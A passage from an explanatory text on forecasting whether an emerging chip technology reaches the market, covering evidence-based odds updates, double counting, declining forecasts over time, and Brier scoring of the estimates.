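| An independent operator publishes good reliability data | 3 | 47% |
| A second manufacturer starts making the chip | 2.5 | 42% |
| A developer raises another round of investment | 1.2 | 26% |
| A laboratory sets another speed record | 1.1 | 24% |
| The main developer cancels its planned product | 0.25 | 7% |

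A repeat order is strong evidence because the customer has seen the chip's faults and still wants more. A single purchase is weaker. IBM sold a TrueNorth system in 2016, for example, but no wider market followed. An ordinary sale, on terms open to other customers, would settle the question. Independent reliability data matter because the developer did not choose which failures to report. A second manufacturer has spent its own money on the process, and its success suggests that the yield does not depend on one team's skill.

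Devices that stay in the laboratory set records as readily as devices that reach the field. Carbon-nanotube processors, for example, became much larger between 2013 and 2019 but remained research devices. An investment round shows that investors are hopeful, but they may have relied on the same roadmap as the expert panel. Money set aside for a production line deserves more weight than money for further research.

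The effect of a cancellation depends on who else is working on the device. Panasonic brought out a memory related to the memristor even though HP and Hynix never sold theirs.

Double counting can occur here as well. Counted separately, a repeat order and a second manufacturer would together multiply the odds by 10 and raise the forecast to 75 per cent. But if the developer hired the second manufacturer to fill that order, both reflect one customer's decision, and the second manufacturer adds little evidence.

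The forecast should also fall when there is no news, because less time remains before the deadline. If the median lag is 18 years and half of chips eventually reach the field, the lag-based estimate is 11 per cent at the end of year 9. If there is still no product, it falls to 7 per cent by the end of year 11 and to under 3 per cent by the end of year 13.

### Scoring the forecast

At the end of year 14, the forecaster can score each figure with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the chip is on sale and 0 if it is not, and lower scores are better. (The original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a question like this one.)

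| Forecast | Score if the chip is on sale | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (lags) | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 18% (double weight on lags) | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 23% (equal weights) | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 40% (panel) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% (no idea) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

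which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

The outcome for one chip can't show which method is best. If the chip is not on sale, the 11 per cent forecast scores best, and if it is, the panel's forecast does. Either way, the combined forecasts score worse than one of the forecasts they combine, although they may do better over many questions. Suppose the true chance is 23 per cent for each of many independent chips. About 100 chips would be needed for the expected advantage of forecasting 23 rather than 40 per cent to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Comparing 23 with 18 per cent in the same way would take more than 1,100 chips, so scores will probably never settle the choice between equal and double weights.

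Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking many questions with short deadlines. One that ran from 2011 to 2015 used hundreds of questions, most of which closed within a year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. An organiser can do something similar by asking the chip panel each year about several competing devices and about events such as the opening of a pilot line or the release of a working compiler. The answers would give the panel a track record well before year 14, which would provide a better basis for choosing *r*. The organiser should save the lag-based figure, the panel's average and the combined forecast separately, with the date and the exact wording of the question, so that nobody has to reconstruct them after the outcome is known.
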